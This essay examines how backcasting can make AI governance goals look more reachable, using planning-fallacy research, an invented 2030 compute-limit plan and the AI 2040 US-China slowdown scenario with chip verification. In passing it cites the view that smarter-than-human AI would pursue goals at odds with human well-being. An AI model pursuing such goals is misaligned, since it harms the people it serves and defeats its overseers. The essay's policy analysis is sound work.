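# How planning backward from a goal can make hard AI goals look reachable

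## What makes a plan for a hard AI goal look more reachable than it is?

Backcasting is a way of planning that starts with a desired future and works backward to find a pathway, the ordered steps by which people could reach it from today. The method developed in energy and environmental policy, and many writers on artificial intelligence now plan in much the same way, often without calling it backcasting. They start with a treaty, a halt to development or a solved technical problem, and then work out the steps that could lead to it. A pathway can make its goal look closer than the evidence warrants, even when the author is honest and each step looks sensible on its own.

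The most important goals here concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. They stress how uncertain any prediction is, but do not rule out that progress will keep accelerating over the next few years. Much of the worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, holds that AI smarter than humans will pursue goals at odds with human well-being, and according to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) it wants governments to halt development or regulate it strictly.

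Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance AI could bring "need to avoid the risks involved". Semafor also mentions critics who want faster development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence must end in catastrophe.

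### Starting from the end

A forecaster starts from present conditions and asks where they lead. In *Backcasting*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Leif Thomas Olsen explains that backcasting instead starts from a desired future. Planners then ask which premises people would have to accept to take the required actions, and which incentives might lead them to accept those premises. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends the method to officials as a workshop exercise for finding what would help or hinder a desired future and for drawing up an action plan.

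Backcasting, or planning backward from a goal, does not yield a probability that the goal will be reached, and its originator, John Robinson, did not intend it to. The Cynefin Company, a consultancy, quotes him as describing backcasting as concerned "not with what futures are likely to happen" but with how people can obtain desirable ones. His 1990 article setting out the method is titled *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*. According to Kok (2011), backcasting scenarios often reflect their writers' values and are mostly either optimistic or pessimistic.

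The time span matters too. Robinson proposed planning backward for changes over 20 to 100 years. Olsen advises setting the desired future at least eight to ten years ahead, and further for infrastructure or social change. Over fifty years a planner can reasonably ignore many of today's obstacles, because governments change and equipment wears out anyway, but plans for AI often allow far less time.

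### An invented plan

The following plan is invented. No government or organisation has proposed it in this form, and it serves only as a fixed example. Its goal is that by the end of 2030 a verified limit on the largest AI training runs is in force in the United States and China. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and the largest ones need great numbers of specialised chips in big data centres, which outsiders can find and count more easily than they can count ideas. Verification means the inspections, records and devices by which each party checks that the other complies. Working backward from 2030, the author arrives at six steps:

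1. Both leaders decide to negotiate.
2. Negotiators agree a text.
3. Engineers build and test the verification equipment.
4. Both states pass the law they need.
5. Inspectors take up their posts at declared data centres.
6. Neither side runs a large covert project, that is, a hidden AI programme that breaks its promise.

Read quickly, the list seems reasonable. From October 2026 it leaves a little over four years, about half of Olsen's minimum.

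### Three claims in one list

A reader can take the six steps as support for three different claims. The route claim is that a route to the goal exists, meaning that nothing known about physics or politics strictly rules out a verified limit by 2030. The conditional claim is that the goal would come about if the named actors chose to act. The likelihood claim is that the goal will probably come about.

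These claims need different evidence. One coherent story is enough for the route claim. The conditional claim needs evidence of competence, for instance that engineers can build the equipment and that both states can turn a text into law. For the likelihood claim one also has to know whether the leaders want a limit at all, and whether they will still want it in 2029. In symbols, let G be the goal and A the event that the named actors choose to act. The conditional claim is about P(G | A), the probability of G given A, and the likelihood claim is about P(G). Since no limit comes into force if nobody acts,

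P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A).

Suppose two determined governments would have a 70 per cent chance of reaching a goal, and there is a 10 per cent chance that both become determined. The chance of reaching the goal this way is then 7 per cent. Someone who quotes the 70 per cent figure is right only about the case where both governments are determined, which will probably not happen.

Political philosophers have a closely related disagreement about what makes an outcome feasible. On one well-known account, an outcome is feasible when people would have a reasonable chance of achieving it if they tried. Critics object that this leaves out whatever stops people from trying. Under this account, the invented plan could count as feasible even if neither leader ever picks up the telephone. The definition may be right for arguing about what governments owe their citizens, but it is of limited use to an official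 who has to decide how much money to stake on the plan and what to prepare in case it fails.

A claim that a route to the goal exists tends to turn into a claim that the goal is likely through a series of small changes. Suppose somebody says that a verified limit is impossible, and the author replies with the six steps. This is a fair reply, since a single coherent route refutes "impossible". The author then adds dates, because a plan needs them, and "if both leaders decide to negotiate" becomes "spring 2027: both leaders decide to negotiate". The condition is gone, although nobody has shown that it will be met. The reader then checks the steps one at a time, finds each believable, and concludes that the whole plan is believable too. But if each step has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of about 26 per cent (0.8 to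 the sixth power) and will probably fail.

Detail also makes a plan look more reachable. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay that urges people to test proposals by writing concrete scenarios, warns that someone who has written a scenario in painstaking detail may overestimate its likelihood. The essay cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely. It adds that writers can gain confidence from being concrete while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. The group has reason to play down this flaw in its own method, so the warning deserves some weight, but it would take experiments to measure how far planning backward misleads people.

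### Why a fixed endpoint invites motivated reasoning

Wanting a plan to work can make it look more reachable than it is. In motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects which evidence a person seeks and how strictly they judge it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is and tend to think harder and more carefully, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with directional goals also want to be rational, so they try to build a justification that would convince a dispassionate observer. To do this, they search memory for facts and rules that help and combine these into new supporting beliefs, without noticing that a different wish would have turned up different material. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

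Motivated reasoning has limits. In one study that Kunda reviewed, people read an article about caffeine and disease. Those whose own habits made the finding threatening found the article less persuasive than other readers did. They could still tell the stronger parts of its method from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them a little lower.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't, and that they nearly always find some support for the first and some flaw in the second. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this idea on 44 students in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). The students saw four cards, each with a person's emotional type on one side and an early or late death on the other. They had to choose the two cards that would test the rule that everyone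 of a certain type had died early. Most people overlook the "late death" card, which could refute the rule. The students were more likely to look for this counterexample when they disliked the conclusion. When the rule implied an early death for people like themselves, 46 per cent chose correctly, compared with 10 per cent when it concerned the other emotional type. The sample was small (only 13 students solved the puzzle), but a second study with a threatening stereotype found the same pattern.

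People who plan backward from a goal seldom dislike the conclusion. The method also puts them in the "Can I?" position from the start, because they take the endpoint as given and look for a way to reach it. They can stop at the first route that gets there. If a step can't happen under present conditions, they add an earlier step on paper that changes the conditions. A forecaster who met the same obstacle could lower the odds or move the date, but a backcaster who holds both the goal and the date fixed can only add steps.

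The AI Futures Project reports that, while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, it noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, to an earlier part of the story. This was probably an improvement, since the discovery also changed the group's view of what governments should do now. But a new step in a scenario is as easy to write whether or not engineers could finish the work in time, and somebody still has to find out whether they could. This can happen without wishful thinking. A consultant with no opinion about AI, asked to write a route to a limit by 2030, would fill the gap in the same way.

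It is hard to tell how much of a plan's optimism comes from desire. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that the bias seems particularly prevalent where information is ambiguous and easy to bend, and evidence about future treaties on a technology nobody has built yet is very ambiguous. They also point out that people usually already believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the desire could skew their judgment. This is a reason to be careful about accusing planners of wishful thinking. One advocate may think a treaty is workable out of hope, while another may have become an advocate because the treaty looked workable, and the two could write identical plans. In a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues discuss, participants stated separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported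 it, then judged the quality of a fictitious study. Both the belief and the support contributed to bias in their judgments.

### Self-deception, salesmanship and open idealisation

Motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense is a form of self-deception, in which the author believes the plan and is unaware of having judged it leniently. In deliberate salesmanship, the author privately thinks the odds are poor and leaves this out to win support. In an open idealisation, the author tells readers that the plan rests on a favourable assumption and asks them to see what follows from it, as engineers do when they ignore friction in a first calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the AI Futures Project's latest scenario "a wish list". The group's own *AI 2040* presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for".

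Labeling a plan "plausible enough to aim for" does not settle everything. The label is not a forecast, but it implies that the chance of success is not negligible, and a reader may fairly ask what that judgment is based on. The label may also get lost, because a summary of a long plan is likely to keep the steps and drop the preface.

There is a reasonable argument for presenting a plan hopefully to win support. Olsen points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work toward it. On this view, a hopeful pathway might help bring about its own success, and a careful estimate of 7 per cent might help prevent it. The argument has force for step 1 of the invented plan, where each leader's willingness to negotiate may depend on believing that the other is willing. It is much weaker for step 3, because confidence can attract money and engineers but cannot make an untested device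 work. Officials who believe the hopeful version may also not prepare for the case in which the limit never arrives.

An outsider with only the text can recognise an idealisation if the author has declared it, but usually cannot tell whether the author is deceiving themselves or overselling the plan. Examining the plan's steps is more productive than judging the author's sincerity.

### Four distortions

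Four faults recur in such plans, and all of them can occur in the invented one.

The first is assumed cooperation, where the planner has rivals take part without showing why it would benefit them. In steps 1 and 2, leaders decide and negotiators agree, but the planner gives neither side a reason to.

A planner shortens timelines by giving institutions whatever time the deadline leaves instead of the time such work usually takes. Steps 2 to 5 have to fit before the end of 2030, and nothing in the list shows that they do.

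A miracle step is a step that a plan needs, but the planner doesn't say who would do it or how, or give evidence that anybody can. Step 3 includes engineers, but no design, budget or test that the equipment would have to pass.

A plan can look more reachable than it is when it leaves out the people who would resist or cheat. Companies might fight the law in step 4, and an official with orders to stay ahead might keep one data centre off the declared list. Step 6 is the most exposed to this because it is a condition that both states have to keep meeting every day after the limit takes effect, and the whole plan fails if they don't.

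## Does planning backward from a goal make people too optimistic?

A plan written forward from today could contain the same four faults, so finding them in a backward plan does not show that planning backward caused them. Psychologists have tested the effect of planning direction, though with dinner dates and term papers rather than treaties. They found that people tend to be too optimistic when they plan in the ordinary way, and in the most direct experiments, those who worked backward expected to finish later than everyone else. These results do not fit the simple claim that working backward makes people optimistic.

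### Predicting from the plan

The planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined in 1979, is the tendency to expect one's own task to finish sooner than similar tasks have in the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate, an estimate that assumed everything would go as well as possible, and one that assumed everything would go as badly as possible. Among the 33 students who finished during the study, the best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third of the group met their best estimate. The worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and even these were too early for about half of the students.

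The same thing happened with ordinary chores and assignments. About a hundred students each named a school task and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. They expected the school tasks to take 5.8 days and the other tasks 5.0, but they took 10.7 and 9.2. On average the students were 74 per cent sure of their predictions for school tasks, but only 37 per cent of those predictions came true. Students who were told in advance that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic, so a wish to impress the experimenter probably doesn't explain the result.

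To see where the predictions came from, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud into a tape recorder while they estimated when they would finish a school project. In the 67 intelligible recordings, 71 per cent of the thoughts concerned plans for the project. One student, for example, planned to go to their parents' place and type the work up there that day. Only 3 per cent of the thoughts concerned things that might go wrong, and 7 per cent concerned past experience of any kind. When asked, students could remember being late, but they attributed it to causes that were unlikely to recur, and they did this more for their own lateness than for a friend's.

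Reminding people of their record was not enough to change this. In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which was about a day before, but their predictions were almost as optimistic as those of students who had recalled nothing. The optimism disappeared only in a group that also had to write a story, based on their past experience, in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. In that group 60 per cent finished when they said they would, compared with 29 per cent of the students who got no such prompt. But the typical error stayed at nearly two days in either direction, because some of the predictions were now too late. The exercise made students more cautious but did not help them predict which assignments would run late.

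Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about somebody doing the assignment. Of these observers, 48 per cent mentioned that person's earlier record, compared with 2 per cent of the people doing the work. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the people doing the work predicted 5.5. The actual figure was 6.8 days, so the observers were too pessimistic.

Later work suggests that neither experience nor being an outside observer reliably removes this optimism. In an informal study, *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021), four researchers tracked their own weekly tasks for nine months. They finished 47 per cent of them in the planned week during the first three months, 59 per cent during the next three and 51 per cent during the last three. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, which pool many people's bets, overestimate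 how often people achieve their own goals. One reason may be that forecasters treat a sincere intention as almost an outcome. A policy plan consists largely of intentions that its author assigns to other people.

### Four experiments on direction

Project managers have long recommended backward planning as a way to make schedules more realistic. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested this advice in *Backward planning*, apparently for the first time. In each of four experiments, they randomly assigned people to one of three groups. Backward planners started with the last step before the goal and worked toward the present. Forward planners listed the steps in the order they would carry them out, and a third group got no instruction about order. Everyone then predicted when they would finish.

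In the first experiment, students imagined it was 2 p.m. on a Saturday and they had to be ready for a dinner date at 8 p.m. In the next, they imagined a 12-page paper due in two weeks, with bonus marks for each day they handed it in early. The last two experiments used real projects that people chose themselves, such as an essay or a bathroom renovation. The table shows how long before the deadline each group expected to finish, so a smaller number means a later, more cautious prediction.

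| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dinner date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Imagined paper | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Own project, due within a month | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Own project, due within two weeks | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected the least time to spare in every experiment, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The difference was about a day for the paper and the real projects. Forward planners and people without instructions gave similar answers, probably because most people plan forward by default.

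A later prediction is more accurate only if people tend to finish later than they predict. In the experiment with a two-week limit, Wiese and colleagues later asked participants when they had finished. Among the 125 who had completed their projects, forward planners had predicted an average of 3.91 days to spare but finished with 1.98, so they were too optimistic by 1.93 days. People without instructions were too optimistic by 1.21 days. Backward planners had predicted 2.82 days to spare and finished with 2.64, an error of only 0.18 days, which could easily be chance.

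Wiese and colleagues attribute this improvement to more cautious predictions, since planning direction had no statistically reliable effect on when people finished. But the backward planners who finished did so roughly 0.7 days earlier than the other finishers, which accounts for about half of their advantage in accuracy. Among the people who finished, neither the difference in predictions nor the difference in finishing times was significant on its own. Backward planning may therefore have worked partly by getting people to finish sooner, which would not help someone whose plan depends on what other governments do. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished, and whose predictions may have been the least accurate.

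Wiese and colleagues also examined how people thought while planning. For the dinner date, backward planners listed about 12.9 steps compared with 11.8 for forward planners, rated obstacles as more likely, and more often said that planning had made them think of things they would otherwise have missed. For the imagined paper, they again reported more such insights and expected more difficulty sticking to the plan, but they did not list more steps. None of these differences appeared for real projects due within a month, and only the difference in insights appeared for projects due within two weeks. The extra steps and insights helped explain the later predicted completion times statistically only in the dinner-date experiment.

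The paper also pools the four experiments and reports a moderate overall effect on predictions and a clear one on obstacles. But its table of effect sizes gives almost identical figures for the first and last experiments on every measure, although their results differed. This looks like a copying error, so the separate experiments are a safer guide than the pooled results. They support fairly well the claim that backward planners predict later finishes, but give only weak support to the claim that they do so because they see more obstacles.

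The experiments also show that people can accurately estimate the hours a task will take and still be wrong about when they will finish it. Participants in the follow-up had expected to spend 17.4 hours on their projects and spent 17.3, yet they finished about a day later than they had predicted. They had misjudged how much would keep them from working. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on how students manage their studies, notes that researchers still disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate the time a task takes. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing working hours with completion dates.

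### Confidence, detail and desire

People can expect to finish later and still feel more confident that they will finish. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planners were more motivated, had higher expectations of reaching their goals and felt less time pressure than forward planners. The experiments dealt mainly with students preparing for exams and job interviews. The advantage appeared when the goal was complex, such as a final exam with many things to study. For a simpler midterm, backward planning did not increase motivation, and backward planners felt more time pressure.

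This is the closest the experiments come to the worry about policy plans, because expecting to reach the goal is much closer to the likelihood claim than predicting a finishing date is. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that backward planners are more confident because someone who starts at the goal assumes that the effort succeeded, while someone who starts from the present has to think about what might prevent success. Wiese and colleagues found roughly the opposite about obstacles in two of their experiments, so this explanation is doubtful. Backward planners may also have been right to feel more confident. In one of the experiments by Park and colleagues, students planned for a real exam, and the backward planners scored better although the groups had aimed for similar grades.

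Ünlü's 2024 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, is less reassuring. Participants planned an event one month or six months away. Backward planners had higher expectations of success and felt less time pressure than forward planners, particularly when the event was six months away. But their plans were not significantly clearer to them, and they did not find planning easier. If that result holds up, working backward can raise confidence about reaching a distant goal without giving the planner a better grasp of how to get there. The result deserves little weight by itself because it comes from one unpublished thesis, the event was imaginary, and nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified.

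Planning in more detail also has mixed effects. Breaking a task into parts sometimes makes people more realistic because they notice steps they would have overlooked, but Wiese and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked and others in which it did not. It seems to help less when the task is far in the future. Wiese and colleagues also cite 2003 work by Buehler and Griffin in which asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made their predictions more optimistic, probably because people plan for success and extra detail gives them a fuller picture of things going well.

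Considering how a plan might go wrong does not necessarily make people less optimistic. In experiments that Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues published in 2000, people predicting when they would finish focused on optimistic scenarios and ignored pessimistic ones. Asking them to write scenarios that differed from their original plans did not change their predictions. So an author can write a chapter on what might go wrong and remain just as confident.

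Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely, through what Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to rate the victory they had imagined as more likely. Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain how it might have led to a particular event later in the patient's life. The participants then rated that event as more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Psychologists call this an explanation effect.

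Much like the people in Ross's experiment, a backcaster explains what led to an event that has not happened. Someone writing the invented plan could start out unsure whether a verified limit will exist by 2030, spend a month explaining how it came about, and end up more convinced without learning anything new about either government. Calling the plan hypothetical might not prevent this. Premortems, in which planners suppose that the plan has failed and list the reasons, use the same effect to make failure seem more likely.

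The effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching an invented disease. People thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture. Someone planning backward who struggles to write a step might therefore lose confidence in it, and smooth writing that hides the difficulty would remove that warning. However, these are old laboratory studies of single judgments, and none compared backward planning with forward planning.

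The effect of desire is harder to separate out. Desirability bias, on which Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in 2007, is the tendency to think an outcome is more likely because one wants it. Wiese and colleagues suggest that this bias may lead people who want to finish promptly to dismiss obstacles, and that this could be why prompting people to think about problems so often fails. They also cite findings that people are more likely to underestimate how long a task will take when they have a motive to finish early. People seemed more willing to take obstacles into account when they imagined their own task from an outside observer's point of view.

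This agrees with Kunda's account of directional goals, but the evidence allows other explanations. A student who wants to finish early may also plan to work harder, which would make the predicted date earlier without any bias in how the student weighs evidence. The observers in the 1994 experiments did not share the students' wish to finish early, but they also knew less about the students' plans. Either difference could explain why they predicted later dates.

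### What carries over to a policy plan

The people in these experiments were planning their own work, and a student who decides to start an essay on Tuesday can usually do so. In the invented plan for a verified limit on AI training, the author controls none of the six steps, and two of them are decisions by heads of government. Backward planning may have made the students more accurate partly by making them quicker, but an analyst who plans a treaty backward does not make another country's negotiators work faster.

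The backward planners were more cautious, predicting that they would finish about a day closer to the deadline. They had room to do this because most of them expected to finish well before it. But the results left out predictions of missing the deadline. The timeline for the dinner date stopped at 8 p.m., the answers for the imagined paper ran from zero to 14 days before the due date, and in the experiment with projects due within a month, Wiese and colleagues removed 17 people who predicted finishing late. These experiments therefore don't show whether planning backward makes people more or less willing to admit that a deadline is out of reach.

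This question applies to the invented plan, whose author has fixed the deadline at the end of 2030 and has no slack. If building and testing the verification equipment turns out to need an extra year, a student in the same position would report a later finish. The plan's author can only shorten the other steps, so a reader of the schedule won't see the extra year.

Fixed dates might reverse the effect that Wiese and colleagues found. They mention that backward planners may be anchoring on the deadline, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. In an earlier set of experiments, people predicted earlier finishes when they adjusted from today's date than when they adjusted from the deadline. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains everything, because backward planners also thought about steps and obstacles, but those process results were the weaker part of their evidence.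 Someone likely to finish before the deadline becomes more cautious when drawn toward it. But an engineer who would expect working verification equipment in 2033 if asked without a plan would become more optimistic when drawn toward a 2030 deadline.

Students' deadlines are also enforced in a way that a policy plan's are not. In the 1994 research on chores and assignments, 81 per cent of students with an external deadline for their school project met it, even though most missed their own earlier prediction. A teacher had set the date and would enforce it. The thesis writers, who had no such deadline, finished on average three weeks later than they had predicted. Whoever writes a backcast usually chooses the date, and writing "by the end of 2030" in a plan does not give anybody the power to enforce it.

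The difference in scale further weakens the comparison. The longest real project in the experiments on planning direction was due within a month, and most participants were undergraduates planning alone. Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning might help most with distant projects, since people picture distant tasks in an especially simplified way, but they did not test this or study groups. Optimism does occur at the top of large organisations. Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes an experiment by Ana Guinote in which people who had been made to feel powerful were more likely to underestimate how long a task would take. Ministers and the heads of AI companies, whom policy planners most need to persuade, may be especially ready to believe a plan's dates.

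### Which ingredient is to blame

Of the possible reasons that planning backward could make people too optimistic, the direction itself has the least support. In the only experiments that compared predicted finishing dates, working backward made people more cautious, and in one case more accurate. It may also make them more confident of success, but nobody has shown that this confidence is misplaced. Experiments therefore give little support for objecting to a policy plan merely because its author worked backward.

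A detailed story in which everything goes right is a better-supported cause of optimism than planning backward. Such stories appear in the think-aloud recordings, the work on detailed plans and the explanation effects. Forward planners also produce them without being asked to, so an author could not avoid the problem by starting from the present. Wanting the outcome probably adds to the optimism, though the experiments don't show how much, and advocates of a treaty care more about the result than students do about an essay.

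The fixed endpoint seems the most likely source of the optimism specific to policy backcasts, because it stops planners from moving the date later, which is the one way backward planners became more realistic. This argument is based on how the method works, and it could be wrong. A fixed date might alarm some planners, who would see how little time each step leaves and drop the goal.

An experiment could test whether planning backward makes people too optimistic. Researchers would ask people to plan a project that depends on the cooperation of others, such as getting several departments to agree on a shared timetable. Half would plan backward and half forward, and within each half some would have a fixed finishing date while others could move theirs. Everyone would estimate the chance of finishing by a given date, and the researchers would compare these estimates with how often such projects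 finished by then. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, even with students, and there would be far too few treaties to make the same comparison for them.

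## What does a plan gain by assuming that rival states will cooperate?

A plan for a treaty depends on decisions that other governments make. Experiments on essays and dinner dates are a poor guide to those decisions, so a detailed real plan is more useful here. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project has been open about the odds and about which part of the story it idealised. That makes the scenario a fair test of how assuming cooperation affects a plan, because carelessness or concealment can't explain the result.

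A planner who assumes that rival states will cooperate can work out what a deal should contain, and what might follow from it, without first showing that anyone would sign. This is useful because someone should do that work before a crisis. But the assumption of cooperation, on which the rest of the plan depends, may end up with the least support.

### The story to 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. Hamamoto is a consultant who wrote the page with the help of AI, partly as marketing, but in October he went back to the 90-page text and its supplements and listed his earlier errors.

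In the story, AI agents form a second American workforce by 2027, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the president calls for an end to the race and invites China to join a slowdown, and Beijing agrees. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, the two governments send inspectors to each other's sites, and everyone pauses new training runs while existing models keep serving customers. By the end of that year most of the world has joined the arrangement, called the Consortium.

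Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private. Firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, progress stays reversible, so if the deal collapses, the two sides lose the computing power they have added since it began.

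The economy then grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops making it more capable and puts it to work on alignment. The happy ending depends on that work succeeding. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, people hand institutions over to AI systems they now trust, and a careful move to superintelligence begins.

The authors describe Plan A as a recommendation, and their odds fit that. According to Hamamoto, the five authors who gave estimates put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent. All five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely path, at 25 to 50 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain the higher figures.

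Eli Lifland, a co-author, also estimated what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. He gave Plan A a 42 per cent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 10 per cent for the race. Lifland calls these figures rough guesses. They are estimates of P(G | A), while the 3 to 15 per cent is an estimate of P(A). Multiplying the two gives a 1 to 6 per cent chance of reaching a great future through Plan A. Hamamoto's first version, from July, presented the 42 per cent as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this, but until then his readers saw a conditional estimate that looked like a forecast, even though the team had published both numbers.

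### Wise at home, realistic abroad

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the text, explains that the story gives America extra foresight and determination and has it make "only good choices". Everyone else behaves as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves them. The authors therefore had to find reasons for China to sign, and Alexander says this was among the parts they worked on most. They could have skipped that work by assuming that both governments had good intentions.

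Many of the objections concern the American half. The reviewer at Semafor wrote that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that the scenario seems to require American leaders to have adopted, by 2028, the AI safety community's view that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from policy on China. Without that view, the reader argued, a politician sees AI and China as unrelated issues. The reader also wondered why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, since it would have strong political motives to do so.

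In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the United States is not a single actor. Private firms own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. He also thinks the plan gives each country the strengths of both, with America gaining Chinese-style command over industry and China gaining American-style openness to audit.

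The authors can reply that every recommendation assumes someone will follow it, just as a doctor who describes what a treatment will do assumes the patient will take the pills. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling.

This defence covers one decision well, but Plan A needs the United States to make good decisions every year from 2029 to 2040, through at least two more presidential elections. Alexander himself asks where the political will would come from in the later years. The authors answer that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians see which policies work, but this is a second large assumption to support the first. The authors do allow for failure. Friedman reports that their own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming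 seriously impaired within ten years, though the story follows a case in which neither happens.

### Why China would sign

In the scenario, Beijing shares Washington's worries about social disruption, lost jobs and AI that nobody controls. It also fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander explains that an enforced tie would be better for China because it is losing the race.

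Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials worry about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, though the institute campaigns for a treaty and so has a reason to look for good news. In November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has written of a "self-accelerating trend" in which models improve themselves. But concern about a danger doesn't show that a government would accept foreign inspectors to reduce it. Fortune (2026) reported that when Xi called for "a symphony of global cooperation" in July 2026, he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI. The cooperation he wants may well be fewer American restrictions on China.

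The claim that China knows it is losing is weaker. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that Beijing would see this as the start of its downfall. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and a confident rising power seems unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid falling behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, similarly says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

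One of the scenario's authors replied to the blogger that if China did catch up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would significantly undermine the argument that China would want a deal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the party falling behind generally does. This only partly helps the plan, because a deal needs both governments to want it at the same time, and on this reasoning whatever makes one keener makes the other less keen. Only a shared fear, such as losing control of AI, could make both keener.

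Friedman doubts that fear alone would persuade China to cooperate. He says the authors expect the Chinese Communist Party to change its position once it understands the stakes, and so treat disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposes their research and limits their military.

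### A deal for governments that distrust each other

Alexander writes that the agreement has to be worth signing even for a government that expects the other side to cheat as much as it can. The authors therefore base it on control of the AI chip supply. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, and nearly all are in the United States, China or states that depend on one of those two countries. Under joint control, the factories would ship chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would monitor them.

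Both governments would then trace existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and many of the others can be found through sales records. Alexander puts the traceable share at 98.5 per cent, while Hamamoto finds in the main text that each side becomes confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. The governments would move the chips into licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment would show each side what the other was computing. Engineers have yet to finish much of this equipment.

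The last safeguard is a threat, which the authors call mutually assured compute destruction ("compute" is computing power). By 2034 the world in the scenario has computing power equal to 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips. China has built its new data centres in Canada and America has built its in Mongolia, so that each could easily seize the other's. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to take the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the equipment before they could. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. 80,000 Hours also mentions kill switches that the rival controls. Either way, a government that abandoned the deal would lose the computing power it had gained while the deal lasted, without anyone having to die.

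### What assumed cooperation amounts to

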